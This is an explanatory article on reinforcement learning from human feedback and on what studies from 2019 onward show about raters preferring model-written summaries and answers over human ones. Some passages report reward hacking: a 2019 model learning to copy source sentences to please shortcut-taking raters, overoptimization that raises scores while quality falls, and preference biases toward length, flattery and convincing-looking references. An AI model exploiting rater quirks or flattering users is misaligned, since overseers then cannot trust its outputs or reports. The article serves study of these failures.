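# When Language Models Trained on Human Preferences Are Rated Above Human-Written Texts

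## What does it mean for a model's text to be rated above a human's?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains such a model on people's choices. Raters see two texts for the same prompt and pick the better one, and training then makes the model more likely to write texts like the preferred ones. Researchers first tried this mostly on control problems, and around 2019 they began using it on language models for tasks such as summarizing a post or answering a question, where nobody can write down a formula for a good output. In several of these experiments, raters also compared the model's texts with human-written ones and chose the model's more often than not. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reported an early case at OpenAI, with summaries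 of Reddit posts.

A higher rating for a model's text can mean less than it seems to, depending on who wrote the human texts and how reliably the raters chose. Both points are easier to follow once the training is clear.

### From web text to a preferred answer

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of text. Stiennon and colleagues used models pretrained on 200 to 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia. A pretrained model mostly just continues text. The RLHF Book, the online edition of a textbook by Nathan Lambert, illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model, continued with George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the rights of plant breeders.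 Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through the later stages of training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, uses the same next-token training on a much smaller set of demonstrations, which are texts people write to show the model how to do a task. The model learns to imitate all of them, including the poor ones. Stiennon and colleagues also point out that this training does not distinguish important errors, such as making up a fact, from unimportant ones, such as choosing one synonym over another.

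Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries. Before seeing the original post, their raters wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which brought out ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story would miss. Then they marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the preferred answer in a comparison only has to be better than the alternatives, and all the answers may be wrong.

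People could not keep up with the rest of the training by hand (each main run in the summarization study went through a million summaries), so researchers use the comparisons to train a reward model. This is a language model with a new final layer that gives each text a single number, r. The numbers have a definite meaning, which comes from a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Suppose each text has some positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Write each strength as e raised to the power r, divide top and bottom by A's strength, and the result is

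P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises that chance to 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), a study of a model that answered questions by searching the web, gives the same figure. A two-point lead gives 88%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Only the difference between scores affects these chances, so the zero point can be set anywhere. Stiennon and colleagues set it at the average score of the human reference summaries.

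Training fits the scores by minimizing −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons. The loss is 0.31 for a pair that the reward model ranks correctly by one point, and 1.31 for a pair it ranks wrongly by one point. In *Lecture 2* of his course on the method, Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation, not a law of nature. The slides for the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* list some ways it fails: preferences drift while people are rating, depend on framing, and can be circular on complex material. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of single scores can reproduce those preferences.

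Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes a text, the reward model scores it, and the training raises the probability of whatever scored well. Left unchecked, this goes wrong, because the reward model is only a stand-in for the raters and has seen a narrow range of texts. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model that the process started with. For a given text the full reward is

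r(text) − β × log(probability under the new model / probability under the starting model).

The average of that logarithm over the texts the new model writes is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, so the penalty is called a KL penalty. In their main runs, Stiennon and colleagues set β to 0.05, so a text that had become ten times as likely as at the start lost about 0.12 points. The penalty keeps the model from collapsing onto one way of writing and keeps its outputs close to the kind of text for which the reward model's scores are meaningful. Lambert explains that a smaller β lets the optimizer move the model further from its starting point to increase reward. Moving too far leads to overoptimization, where the score keeps rising while the real quality of the texts falls.

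A much simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which takes n outputs for the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, with no further training. Nakano and colleagues used 4, 16 and 64 samples. This method keeps outputs fairly close to those of the starting model. By Stiennon and colleagues' figures, taking the best of 64 gives a KL divergence of 3.2 from the starting model, compared with 14 for their largest summarizer after reinforcement learning.

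This three-stage recipe of fine-tuning, reward modeling and reinforcement learning was standard when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. By 2026, according to Lambert, developers put leading models through many more rounds of training, including heavy reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. A model that improves at mathematics this way learns from whether its answers are correct rather than from human approval.

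### Who wrote, who demonstrated and who rated

In these experiments, "human" can refer to the people who wrote the reference texts that the model's texts are compared with, the people who wrote the demonstrations that the model learned to imitate, or the people who did the rating. These groups may overlap completely, partly or not at all, even within one study.

| Comparison | Wrote the human text | Wrote the demonstrations | Rated |
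|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues: model against Reddit summaries | Reddit users, summarizing their own posts | The same Reddit users | Contractors whom the researchers hired and trained |
| Nakano and colleagues: model against demonstrators | Contractors, using the same web browser as the model | The same contractors | Contractors from the same pool |
| Nakano and colleagues: model against Reddit answers | Reddit users whose answers had the most votes | Contractors | New contractors with minimal instructions |

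In the summarization study, Reddit users wrote the summaries that the model outdid, and a different group of people rated them. The raters never wrote summaries for training because Stiennon and colleagues found that paying for a comparable amount of high-quality demonstrations would be too expensive. Their win rate is therefore evidence about Reddit users' summaries and doesn't show how well the raters would have done at the same task. The WebGPT comparison with demonstrators comes much closer to showing this, since Nakano and colleagues recruited demonstrators and raters together and gave them very similar criteria for writing and judging answers.

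### Reading a win rate

The win rate is the share of comparisons in which raters prefer one source's text to another's, so 50% means they prefer each equally often. Nakano and colleagues count a tie as half a win for each side. Suppose a model and a person each write a text for 1,000 prompts, and one rater judges each pair. If raters prefer the model's text 700 times and the person's 300 times, the model's win rate is 70%. The win rate doesn't measure how strongly raters prefer the winning text, so a model could reach 70% with either a slight or a large edge on most prompts.

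Raters make mistakes as well, and random mistakes pull a win rate toward 50%. The rate at which raters agree with each other gives a way to estimate how much. In Stiennon and colleagues' main evaluation two raters agreed 73% of the time. (That a one-point lead in reward also comes to 73% is a coincidence.) Assume that every rater is right with the same probability a, and that raters err independently. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

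a² + (1 − a)² = 0.73, which gives a ≈ 0.84.

Now let q be the share of the 1,000 prompts on which the model's text really is better. The model wins when its text is better and the rater sees it, and also when its text is worse and the rater gets it wrong:

0.84q + 0.16(1 − q) = 0.70, which gives q ≈ 0.79.

Out of 1,000 prompts, the model's text is better on about 794. Raters correctly prefer it on 667 of these and mistakenly prefer it on 33 of the other 206, for a total of 700. So under these assumptions, an observed preference rate of 70% means the model's text is better on about 79% of prompts.

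The assumption that errors are independent can be partly checked. On the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues used for training, raters agreed with each other 72% of the time and with the researchers equally often. A majority vote of three raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, close to the figure of about 78% expected if errors were independent and researchers were no more accurate than raters. But the researchers had written the instructions and trained the raters, so the two groups may share mistakes, which would not show up as disagreement.

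Errors that raters share do not cancel in this way. If all raters mistake length for thoroughness, or miss the same false statement, they will agree more often, and the correction from 70% to 79% will move the estimate further from the truth. Lambert names several such biases that can get into preference data, including a preference for long answers, certain formatting, and answers that flatter the user or echo the user's beliefs.

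The word "mistake" is also a problem because Stiennon and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to comparisons that were hard and subjective. On one set of summaries, the researchers agreed only 73% of the time, but about 95% of the time where they had discussed the comparisons. The rise may come partly from people catching what they had overlooked and partly from people settling on a common taste. When two careful readers want different things from a summary, there is no fact about which text is better, so the 79% can't be measuring one.

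### Writing well and judging well

Demonstrations rely on people's ability to write a good text, while comparisons rely on their ability to judge one. A reader may see immediately that a summary omits the point of a story, yet be unable to write a better summary in under 48 tokens, the limit in the summarization study. Lambert says a core intuition for why preference data works is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

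How much easier it is to compare answers than to write one depends on the task. Nakano and colleagues' contractors took about 15 minutes to write a demonstration and about 10 to compare two answers, so comparing saved little time. Raters judged whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported a claim, so an answer could pass and still be false. The researchers did not ask them to find out for themselves whether a claim was true, because that would have been difficult and subjective.

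This distinction affects whether an AI system that learns from people's approval can do better than those people. A system that could only copy their writing would be more or less limited by the quality of that writing, while one that learns from their preferences is limited by their judgment. It might write better than any of its raters while keeping every mistake they fail to notice. Proposals for approval-directed agents, which would take whatever action an overseer would rate most highly, depend on the same point. An error in a summary does fairly little harm, as Stiennon and colleagues note, and anyone who reads the original can catch it. They expected the mistakes of more capable systems to be harder to spot and to do more harm.

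The evidence from these experiments bears on four claims, and support for one of them is not automatically support for the next.

- **The model beats the dataset's reference texts.** A win rate reliably above 50% is enough to show that raters prefer its texts, whoever wrote the references and however little effort they put in.
- **The model beats what its raters could write.** Here the raters, or people like them, have to attempt the task themselves, under the same instructions and with a comparable amount of time.
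- **The model beats skilled professionals.** This needs human texts by people who do such writing for a living, and preferably judges who know good work in the field when they see it.
- **The model is right where its raters cannot tell.** No win rate can settle this, however lopsided, because a rater who cannot tell truth from error may reward a confident mistake as readily as a correct answer. It takes an independent check, such as an answer key, a program's tests or a later outcome.

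## What did the summarization experiments find?

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI trained a model to summarize Reddit posts, and raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons. The researchers found this worrying because the model had mostly learned to copy sentences from the posts. The next year, largely the same group redesigned the experiment and trained the raters themselves. The win rate was lower, but the result is much better evidence of how the model's summaries compare with human-written ones. Several later studies of preference training have used data from the second experiment.

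### The 2019 model that copied

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues started with a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 that had 774 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They used two collections of texts. TL;DR pairs Reddit posts with summaries by the posts' own writers, and CNN/Daily Mail pairs articles from the two news sites with the sites' short highlights. For each post or article, raters working through the labeling company Scale AI picked the best of four candidate summaries. The main model for each collection learned from 60,000 of these choices and was not trained on the human summaries.

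For the final tests Ziegler and colleagues drew 1,024 texts for each pair of sources. Three raters judged each text, and the majority decided.

| Matchup | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback model beats human references | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences beat human references | 97% | 89% |
| Feedback model beats first three sentences | 45% | 40% |
| Feedback model beats a model that only imitated the references | 97% | 80% |

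The first three sentences of a post, copied unchanged, did just as well against the human summaries as the trained model did, and raters preferred them to the model's summaries. The 96% figure is therefore weak evidence that the model wrote far better than people do.

Majority voting makes these numbers more lopsided than single judgments would be. If each rater independently picks the model's summary with probability p, at least two of three will pick it with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is 0.96 for p = 0.88 and 0.84 for p = 0.75. So if all the texts were equally easy to judge, a single rater would still have preferred the model's summary by a large margin, about 88% of the time on Reddit and 75% on news.

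The trained model mostly copied from the source, much like a summary made by pasting in the text's opening. It copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. For example, its summary of an article about Solar Impulse 2, a solar-powered plane that bad weather had grounded in China, copied a sentence about an overnight stop that had stretched into two and a half weeks.

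The copying was somewhat selective. On Reddit, 28% of the model's summaries began with the post's first three words, but only 0.2% did when the post opened with something like "hi" or "okay". Ziegler and colleagues called the resulting models "smart copiers". They could not show that this skill came from the reward model, since the pretrained model also skipped such openings.

Copying's one real advantage was accuracy. For each model, the researchers read 30 summaries of Reddit posts and 30 of news articles, and counted those that made only claims the source supported. The copying model got 26 right on Reddit and 29 on news, while the model that only imitated human summaries got 8 and 19. Ziegler and colleagues also trained a model on the human summaries first and then on raters' choices. It copied whole sentences far less, 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news, but often paraphrased badly,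 swapping names or running separate sentences together. Only 11 of its Reddit summaries and 20 of its news summaries were accurate, and raters preferred the copying model on 80% of Reddit posts and 74% of news articles.

The copying seems to have a fairly innocent explanation. Raters were told to mark down claims that weren't in the source, but they weren't told to mark down copying. The original model occasionally copied sentences, which were true, and raters rewarded them. Training then made the model copy more often.

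Ziegler and colleagues thought this was not enough because it doesn't explain why raters so strongly preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. They argued that raters had been checking for copying, which is easier than judging quality. A rater can see within seconds that a sentence appears in the source, so one who mostly looks for copying can work fast and seldom approve a false claim.

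The way the researchers collected the data made this hard to catch. The model kept training while raters worked, so each new batch of summaries came from a slightly newer version. By the time anyone identified a poor rater, some of that rater's choices might already have been used to train the reward model. When the researchers checked agreement afterwards on Reddit summaries, two researchers picked the same summary out of four 61% of the time, and two raters did so 46% of the time. A researcher and a rater agreed 38% of the time according to the paper's appendix, or 46% according to its main text. Agreement by chance would be 25%.

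They also warned against testing a model with the same pool of raters whose preferences were used to train it. A high win rate then shows that training has fitted the model to those raters' choices, which can happen when the model exploits quirks in how they rate.

The diagnosis was probably right for Reddit. When Stiennon and colleagues repeated the work with carefully trained raters, simple copying did poorly on Reddit posts. The two studies used somewhat different sets of human summaries, but that seems unlikely to explain the fall from 97%. The news results reflect better on the 2019 raters. The trained raters of 2020 also preferred the first three sentences of an article to the reference summary, partly because the reference summaries were flawed.

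### What changed in 2020

Stiennon and colleagues trained only on Reddit posts because copying text from news articles summarized them so well that there was little chance to test whether a model could write its own summaries. From about 3 million posts, they removed duplicates, posts from forums that a general reader would not understand, and posts longer than 512 tokens. They then kept only posts whose human-written summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long, which left 123,169 posts.

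The length limits were meant to make human and model summaries overlap enough in length for a fair comparison. They also made the remaining human summaries somewhat better on average, because very short summaries were usually poor. The reward model later scored the discarded summaries on average more than half a point below the ones that stayed. By the formula for reward scores, a half-point difference means that raters would prefer the higher-scoring summary about 62% of the time. The resulting set is also narrow in topic, with about two-thirds of its posts concerning relationships.

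The new design made two changes to avoid the 2019 failure. First, the researchers stopped collecting choices while the model was training. They sent raters a large batch of comparisons, retrained the model on everything gathered so far, and then sent another batch, which left time to check the work in between. Ziegler and colleagues had recommended this at the end of their paper.

The researchers also worked directly with the raters, whom they hired through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies. They paid by the hour rather than by the comparison, so nobody earned more by rushing. New raters went through paid training, where they saw which summary the researchers had chosen in some comparisons and why. Those who were too slow or disagreed with the researchers too often did not continue. The rest could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room, at office hours or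 on video calls, and the weakest performers were dismissed as the project went on.

The raters' written instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the same purpose as the post, brevity, and matching the post's style. The researchers told raters that there was no fixed rule for weighing these against each other and that they would learn the balance through practice.

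In 2020, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points) on a set of summaries where researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4), a difference within the margin of error. This closed a gap from 2019, when researchers agreed with one another much more often than with the raters they had hired. (The absolute percentages are not comparable, because the 2019 raters chose among four summaries and the 2020 raters between two.) To check whether raters' standards drifted, the researchers included comparisons between human references and summaries from one of their imitation-trained models in most batches. Raters' preference between the two stayed roughly constant.

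The raters' agreement with the researchers makes it much less likely that they relied on a shortcut, such as checking for copied sentences. It does not provide an independent view of what makes a good summary, because the raters had learned the standard from the researchers.

### What the 2020 raters preferred

Raters preferred summaries from the smaller feedback model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to the human references 61% of the time. They preferred summaries from a model ten times its size that only imitated the references 43% of the time. The larger feedback model, with 6.7 billion parameters, won about 70% of its comparisons, or about 65% after adjusting for summary length.

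If each rater is right 84% of the time, the earlier correction for random rater error raises the 61% to about 66% and lowers the 43% to about 40%. The corrected figures estimate the share of posts on which the model wrote the better summary.

Without training on raters' comparisons, even the much larger model produced summaries that fell short of the human-written ones it had learned from. The human effort behind the two kinds of model was unequal, though, because the feedback models learned from tens of thousands of careful paid judgments, while the imitation models had only what Reddit users happened to write.

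Raters also scored summaries one at a time on a seven-point scale for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. A summary that left out one important piece of information could get no more than about a 4 for coverage, and one that made any claim not in the post, however small, could get no more than a 5 for accuracy. The larger feedback model got the top overall score for 45% of its summaries, compared with 23% for the human references and 20% for an imitation model of the same size.

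The feedback model did better than the imitation models on every quality, most of all on coverage. Coherence was high for every model, so there was little room to improve it. The human summaries were mostly readable enough but tended to leave out some of the information a reader needed.

One of the posts that Stiennon and colleagues printed shows the difference. They chose it because it is short, so it isn't a random sample. A 20-year-old man writes that he has his first date the next day. He had a girlfriend for three years, but they never went on actual dates. He and a girl he met at a festival will cycle to the beach, though the weather is too poor for swimming. He is nervous and excited, and wants tips on what to bring and do.

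In his own summary, which begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship", he says he is going to the beach and is terrified, and asks what to bring and do. The feedback model's summary begins "Going on my first ever date tomorrow, cycling to the beach." It continues with a request for tips on what to do and bring, and describes him as a bit nervous and excited.

The man's own summary is unclear to others because he already knows the story. Someone who hasn't read the post would probably take the opening words to mean that he is dating again after a long relationship ended. He also writes "terrified" in the summary, but only "a bit scared" in the post. The model's summary gets the main fact right and includes when the date is and how they will get there. It leaves out the earlier girlfriend, which is a minor omission, and includes an uninformative "Thanks!". The imitation model's summary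 of the same post includes that he met the girl a few days ago but leaves out that this is his first date.

Raters sometimes put coverage ahead of accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues describe a hard case, a post by a woman who dreads shopping for a wedding dress because her mother left when she was 14 and she may break down in front of her future mother-in-law. The first summary says that she has doubts about her bridal party and about trying on dresses, but it is inaccurate because she never quite says she has doubts about trying on dresses. The second says only that she will cry and offend her mother-in-law, which is accurate but leaves out most of what troubles her. Four raters chose the first summary and three chose the second. When coverage accounts for most of a model's advantage, some of that advantage may come from raters choosing a fuller summary over a more accurate one.

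The evidence suggests that the new model was not simply copying more cleverly. Stiennon and colleagues measured the share of a summary's consecutive word pairs that appeared in the same order in the post. It was 46% for the larger feedback model and 49% for the imitation model of the same size. For the smaller models, it was 53% with feedback and 49% with imitation, so training on raters' choices no longer pushed the model strongly toward copying.

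The reward model had also learned more than surface features. When the researchers reversed who did what to whom in a summary, the larger reward model still preferred the original 97% of the time. When raters made small improvements to existing summaries, it preferred the improved version 83% of the time, close to the 84% of a separate group of raters. But the reward models had flaws. Training a summarization model too hard to score well on an earlier version of the reward model eventually made the summaries worse. On a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice, the smaller reward model preferred human summaries with "What should I do?" added to the end about two-thirds of the time.

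ROUGE, long the usual automatic score for summaries, measures how much of a summary's wording overlaps with the human reference, so it can't show that a summary is better than the reference. Raters clearly preferred the feedback models to the imitation models, but the feedback models scored slightly lower on ROUGE. ROUGE scores matched raters' preferences about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from imitation models, and about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on pairs from the feedback model.

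The 2019 warning about evaluating a model with the same raters who trained it still applies in part, because Stiennon and colleagues' own raters supplied both the training comparisons and the final judgments. By the counts in their appendix, about 28,000 of the 64,832 training comparisons compared a human reference summary with a model's, so the reward model had many chances to learn what these raters disliked about Reddit users' summaries. Different raters, trained differently, might have preferred the model's summaries at a different rate.

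### Later tests on the same posts

A group at Google ran one such test with its own models and evaluators. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of getting the preferences used to train a reward model. One was the usual method, using comparisons made by OpenAI's raters. The other was reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model reads a post and two summaries and gives a probability that each summary is the better one. The judging model was a large version of PaLM 2, and the model being trained was the smallest version.

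In the final evaluation, three people ranked the summaries of each post from best to worst, without ties. Evaluators preferred the summaries from the model trained on human choices to the Reddit references 80% of the time, and those from the model trained on AI choices 79% of the time. Their preferences between the two models were evenly split.

A second set of human evaluators also preferred feedback-trained models' summaries to those written by Reddit users, and by a wider margin. The difference between Google's 80% and OpenAI's 70% doesn't show that Google's training method was better, because the starting models, evaluators and rating procedure also differed. The RLAIF result does show that people can like the results of feedback training even when an AI, rather than a person, chooses between summaries. The AI judge had agreed with OpenAI's raters on 78% of comparisons where those raters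 were confident. A reward model trained on the AI's choices predicted held-out human choices 74% of the time, against 79% for one trained on human choices, but this gap had no visible effect on the evaluators' preferences.

Lee and colleagues also read summaries from both models. The model trained on human choices sometimes added plausible details that were not in the post, such as an age of 20 for the writer. The model trained on AI choices sometimes wrote run-on sentences, or ended with "How do I get over this?" when the writer had not asked that. A small blind comparison of 70 examples found no significant difference between the two in accuracy, coverage or coherence. Evaluators preferred the models' summaries to human ones about 80% of the time, even though some contained invented facts.

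*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The method scores each text by the quantity that ordinary RLHF subtracts as a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and it adjusts the new model until the preferred text in each comparison scores higher than the rejected one.

Here the win rates on Reddit summaries come from judgments by GPT-4, an OpenAI model. A smaller study checked GPT-4's judgments against people's. People compared summaries from a model trained with standard reinforcement learning against those from three alternatives: a model trained by the new method (150 comparisons), the standard model with more random sampling (100), and a model trained only to imitate reference summaries (125). They never compared a model's summaries with the Reddit references. Their judgments can therefore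 support using GPT-4 to judge between models, but they don't show whether people prefer the new method's summaries to those written by Reddit users.

Model judges can also be biased by the order in which summaries appear. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, the large version of PaLM 2 picked the same position both times in 18% of cases, and the smallest version did so in 56%. The researchers averaged over both orders to reduce this bias.

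In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) reanalyzed OpenAI's released comparisons to see how far raters agreed on individual pairs. A win rate gives each pair the same weight, but agreement varied between pairs. Two summaries of a post about a road trip across the US split 22 raters evenly, 11 to 11. For a post by someone dating a married man, all 22 raters chose the summary that stated the situation plainly over one that was confusing about what the friends thought.

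Gooding and Mansoor trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons to test which kind of pair is most useful for training. The set with a spread of agreement levels gave the best predictions of held-out human choices, and the set with the lowest agreement gave clearly the worst. Training on only the highest-agreement pairs worked less well than training on the spread, perhaps because a model learns little about fine distinctions from pairs where one summary is obviously bad.

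In a more recent reanalysis, *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested whether the Bradley–Terry formula behind reward models holds when two texts come from similar sources. Under this formula, the same gap between two scores always gives the same chance of winning. But raters comparing near-copies focus on the few details that differ, so the better text may win more reliably than its score suggests. The researchers found such an effect between related models on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of decisive votes, compared with the 60.3% implied by the two models' results against shared opponents.

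A further analysis used 177,467 of the human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had released, covering 21,462 posts. Raters' choices between two summaries from the same model were 1.17 times as decisive as their choices between a human's summary and a model's. A score gap that gives a 73% chance of winning in a human-against-model comparison would therefore give about a 76% chance between two summaries from the same model.

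The finding did not hold up well. The multiplier was 1.02 in the training comparisons alone and 1.08 in the later comparisons, and both intervals included 1. Among model summaries, pairs closer in meaning were judged less decisively, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. When Bakshi and colleagues simulated data with a known effect, their method's estimates were off by up to about half the size of the effect they were looking for. They called the test inconclusive. It involved no new ratings and does not change the win rates over Reddit users.

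### Where human summaries stayed ahead

On news articles, the larger feedback model of 2020 scored below the human references. Stiennon and colleagues had trained it only on Reddit data before testing it on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Raters gave its summaries an average of 5.25 out of 7, compared with 5.54 for the references. Its summaries averaged 175 characters and the references 314, so it might have scored higher at a similar length.

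The same test shows that outscoring these particular references can mean little. T5, a Google model trained only to imitate them, scored 5.92 and copied much more heavily from the articles. The first three sentences of an article scored 6.23, higher than anything else. Careful raters therefore scored a rule that needs no training above the human writers, over whom the 84% result on this collection in 2019 had looked like a striking victory.

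Whole books were harder still to summarize. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), by Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, applied training on human feedback to novels. A rater can read a Reddit post in a minute or two but can't read a novel for every comparison, so the researchers had the model summarize short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. Raters could give feedback on each smaller step. On average, people who had read the books rated the finished summaries below human-written ones, and the model's summaries matched the human ones in quality on only about 5% of books.

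## What did the question-answering and assistant experiments find?

The summarization experiments could not show whether a model writes better than its own raters. WebGPT, the question-answering model that Nakano and colleagues built at OpenAI in 2021, was tested on this more directly. Raters preferred its answers 56% of the time over answers that demonstrators from the same pool as the raters had written under very similar instructions. Two 2022 studies of general-purpose assistants provide weaker evidence on this point.

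### One browser for people and model

Most of the questions came from ELI5, a dataset of posts from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations. Nakano and colleagues trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to answer them using a text-only web browser. They trained three sizes of the model, the largest with 175 billion parameters.

At each step the model receives the question, part of the current page and a summary of its actions so far, then issues one command. It can search with Bing, follow a link, find a phrase, scroll, go back or quote a passage. Quoting saves the passage as a reference, along with the page's title and domain. When browsing ends, the model receives the question and the saved passages and writes its answer.

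The contractors who wrote demonstrations used a graphical version of the browser with essentially the same information and actions. It omitted the summary of past steps, since people can remember what they have just done. The browser excluded results and links from Reddit and Quora to keep the model from copying answers from those sites.

A model trained only on ordinary text can't use the browser's commands, so training had to start with demonstrations. The researchers collected 6,209 of them, each recording a person's whole search as well as the finished answer, and fine-tuned the model to imitate them. They then collected 21,548 comparisons between pairs of answers. They used about 16,000 of these to train the reward model and kept the rest for evaluation.

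In the full procedure for comparing two answers, raters judged how trustworthy the references were and marked how well they supported each claim. They then compared the answers on several points and gave an overall verdict, in which unsupported claims counted most and answering the core question second. For most of the project, though, everything except the overall verdict was optional on 90% of comparisons, and the reward model learned only from that verdict. Raters agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time, similar to the rates in the summarization study.

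This experiment used 56 contractors, who usually had at least an undergraduate degree. Five of them supplied about half of the data.

The best version of WebGPT used best-of-64 sampling instead of reinforcement learning. Its 175-billion-parameter imitation model searched the web separately for each of its 64 answers to a question.

### A narrow win over the demonstrators

A 56% win rate is a small lead. Raters agreed with each other as often as they did in the summarization study, so the same correction for random error applies, and it suggests that WebGPT's answer was better on about 59% of questions. The model also had 64 attempts at each question, from which a reward model chose one, while each demonstrator wrote only one answer. The result therefore shows that the whole system, including the reward model, slightly outdid the people who had taught it to use the browser, but not that a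 typical answer from the model was better than theirs.

A typical single answer from the imitation model was probably worse than a demonstrator's answer. Raters preferred the best-of-64 answers to single answers from the imitation model 68% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 0.75 points by the formula for reward scores. The best-of-64 answers' 56% win rate over the demonstrators corresponds to a lead of about 0.24 points. If the formula holds across both matchups, the demonstrators were about half a point ahead of the imitation model, which would have won about 37% of comparisons with them. Imitation also fell short of the human texts in the summarization study.

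Collecting more demonstrations would have been an inefficient way to make up the difference. Nakano and colleagues found that doubling the number of demonstrations raised the imitation model's score by about 0.13 points. At that rate, matching the 0.75 points gained by choosing among 64 answers would take almost six doublings, or more than 50 times as many demonstrations. The gains would probably shrink well before then, since a model trained to imitate people is unlikely to surpass them.

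Reinforcement learning helped less than selection did. Raters preferred the reinforcement learning model to the imitation model 58% of the time, and adding reinforcement learning to best-of-64 selection brought little benefit. The researchers warn that a poorly tuned imitation model makes feedback look more valuable than it is. Better tuning alone closed much of the gap they had first seen between imitation and reinforcement learning.

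### A wider win over Reddit

Raters preferred WebGPT's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers by a much wider margin, 69% to 31%. For this comparison, the researchers removed the citations and references from the model's answers, because Reddit answers rarely have any. They also used new contractors and much shorter instructions, hoping to get closer to an ordinary reader's judgment.

Nakano and colleagues nevertheless considered the 56% result more meaningful than the comparison with Reddit posts. WebGPT's citations were removed for the Reddit comparison, and without references it is hard to tell whether an answer is accurate, even with a search engine. The short instructions also left it unclear what raters based their choices on. The comparison was only partly blind, since WebGPT's answers still read differently from Reddit posts. In the 56% comparison, the demonstrators' answers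 had references and a style similar to the model's, and raters used detailed criteria.

The Reddit writers also had a different aim from the demonstrators, who were paid to do the same job as the model. People go to the forum for an original, simplified explanation, but the researchers did not want raters to reward originality. Many questions there get only a few low-effort answers, so the top-voted answer may have had little competition.

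The researchers printed the answers from WebGPT, a human demonstrator and Reddit to a question picked at random from the test set, about why people decided that certain words were "bad" and unfit for social settings. WebGPT answered that there is no single reason, because each word has its own history and its meaning varies between cultures and families, and then described some common types, such as words for bathroom functions and insults about people's religion or skin color. The top Reddit answer recommended a podcast. The demonstrator started with how courts treat harmful speech and went on to the history of some slurs. That answer explains why those words offend but only partly answers the general question.

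These three answers have no ratings, but WebGPT's is the most direct. The Reddit answer is a podcast recommendation, so being better than it is not much evidence of good writing. If many Reddit answers were like this one, the 69% result reflects the poor quality of the forum's answers more than the quality of the model's.

### Was WebGPT more accurate?

WebGPT's answers to ELI5 questions were about as accurate as the demonstrators', according to Nakano and colleagues. OpenAI also reported "a similar level of factual accuracy" when it announced the model, so raters' overall preference for WebGPT came mostly from something other than accuracy.

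The accuracy ratings were also limited because raters checked only whether a claim had support, so an error in a source could get through. For example, the demonstrator's answer about bad words repeats a dictionary website's statement that a certain racist comparison dates back "hundreds of centuries", which would place its origin in the Stone Age. A rater who trusted the website could count that claim as supported.

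The same could happen with the model's answers, and training gives a model some incentive to pick references that raters will find convincing. The researchers did not directly measure how often WebGPT made things up, because raters had trouble spotting subtle cases. The false statements they noticed were typically mistakes in paraphrasing or combining sources.

TruthfulQA, a set of 817 short questions that invite people to repeat a common misconception, provides a more independent check. WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time, which was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. An answer like "I have no comment" counts as true but not informative. The 75% may be slightly inflated because the researchers counted empty answers as true. About 3% of answers were empty after the researchers cut them to 50 tokens and dropped any unfinished sentence.

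OpenAI attributes part of the gap to unreliable sources. For example, when asked whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish, WebGPT answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. GPT-3, given a prompt that encouraged caution, declined to comment on that question and on 49% of the questions overall, whereas WebGPT nearly always attempted an answer.

The slight preference for WebGPT over its demonstrators therefore applies to questions like those in ELI5, but not to questions that people are prone to answer falsely. On those, the model did worse than people even though it could search the web.

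### Hired writers at Anthropic

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared a more general assistant with human writers. Their largest models had 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers talked with the models and chose between two replies at each step. Some asked for help with a task and picked the more helpful reply, while others tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers trained one assistant on both kinds of choices and another on the helpfulness choices alone.

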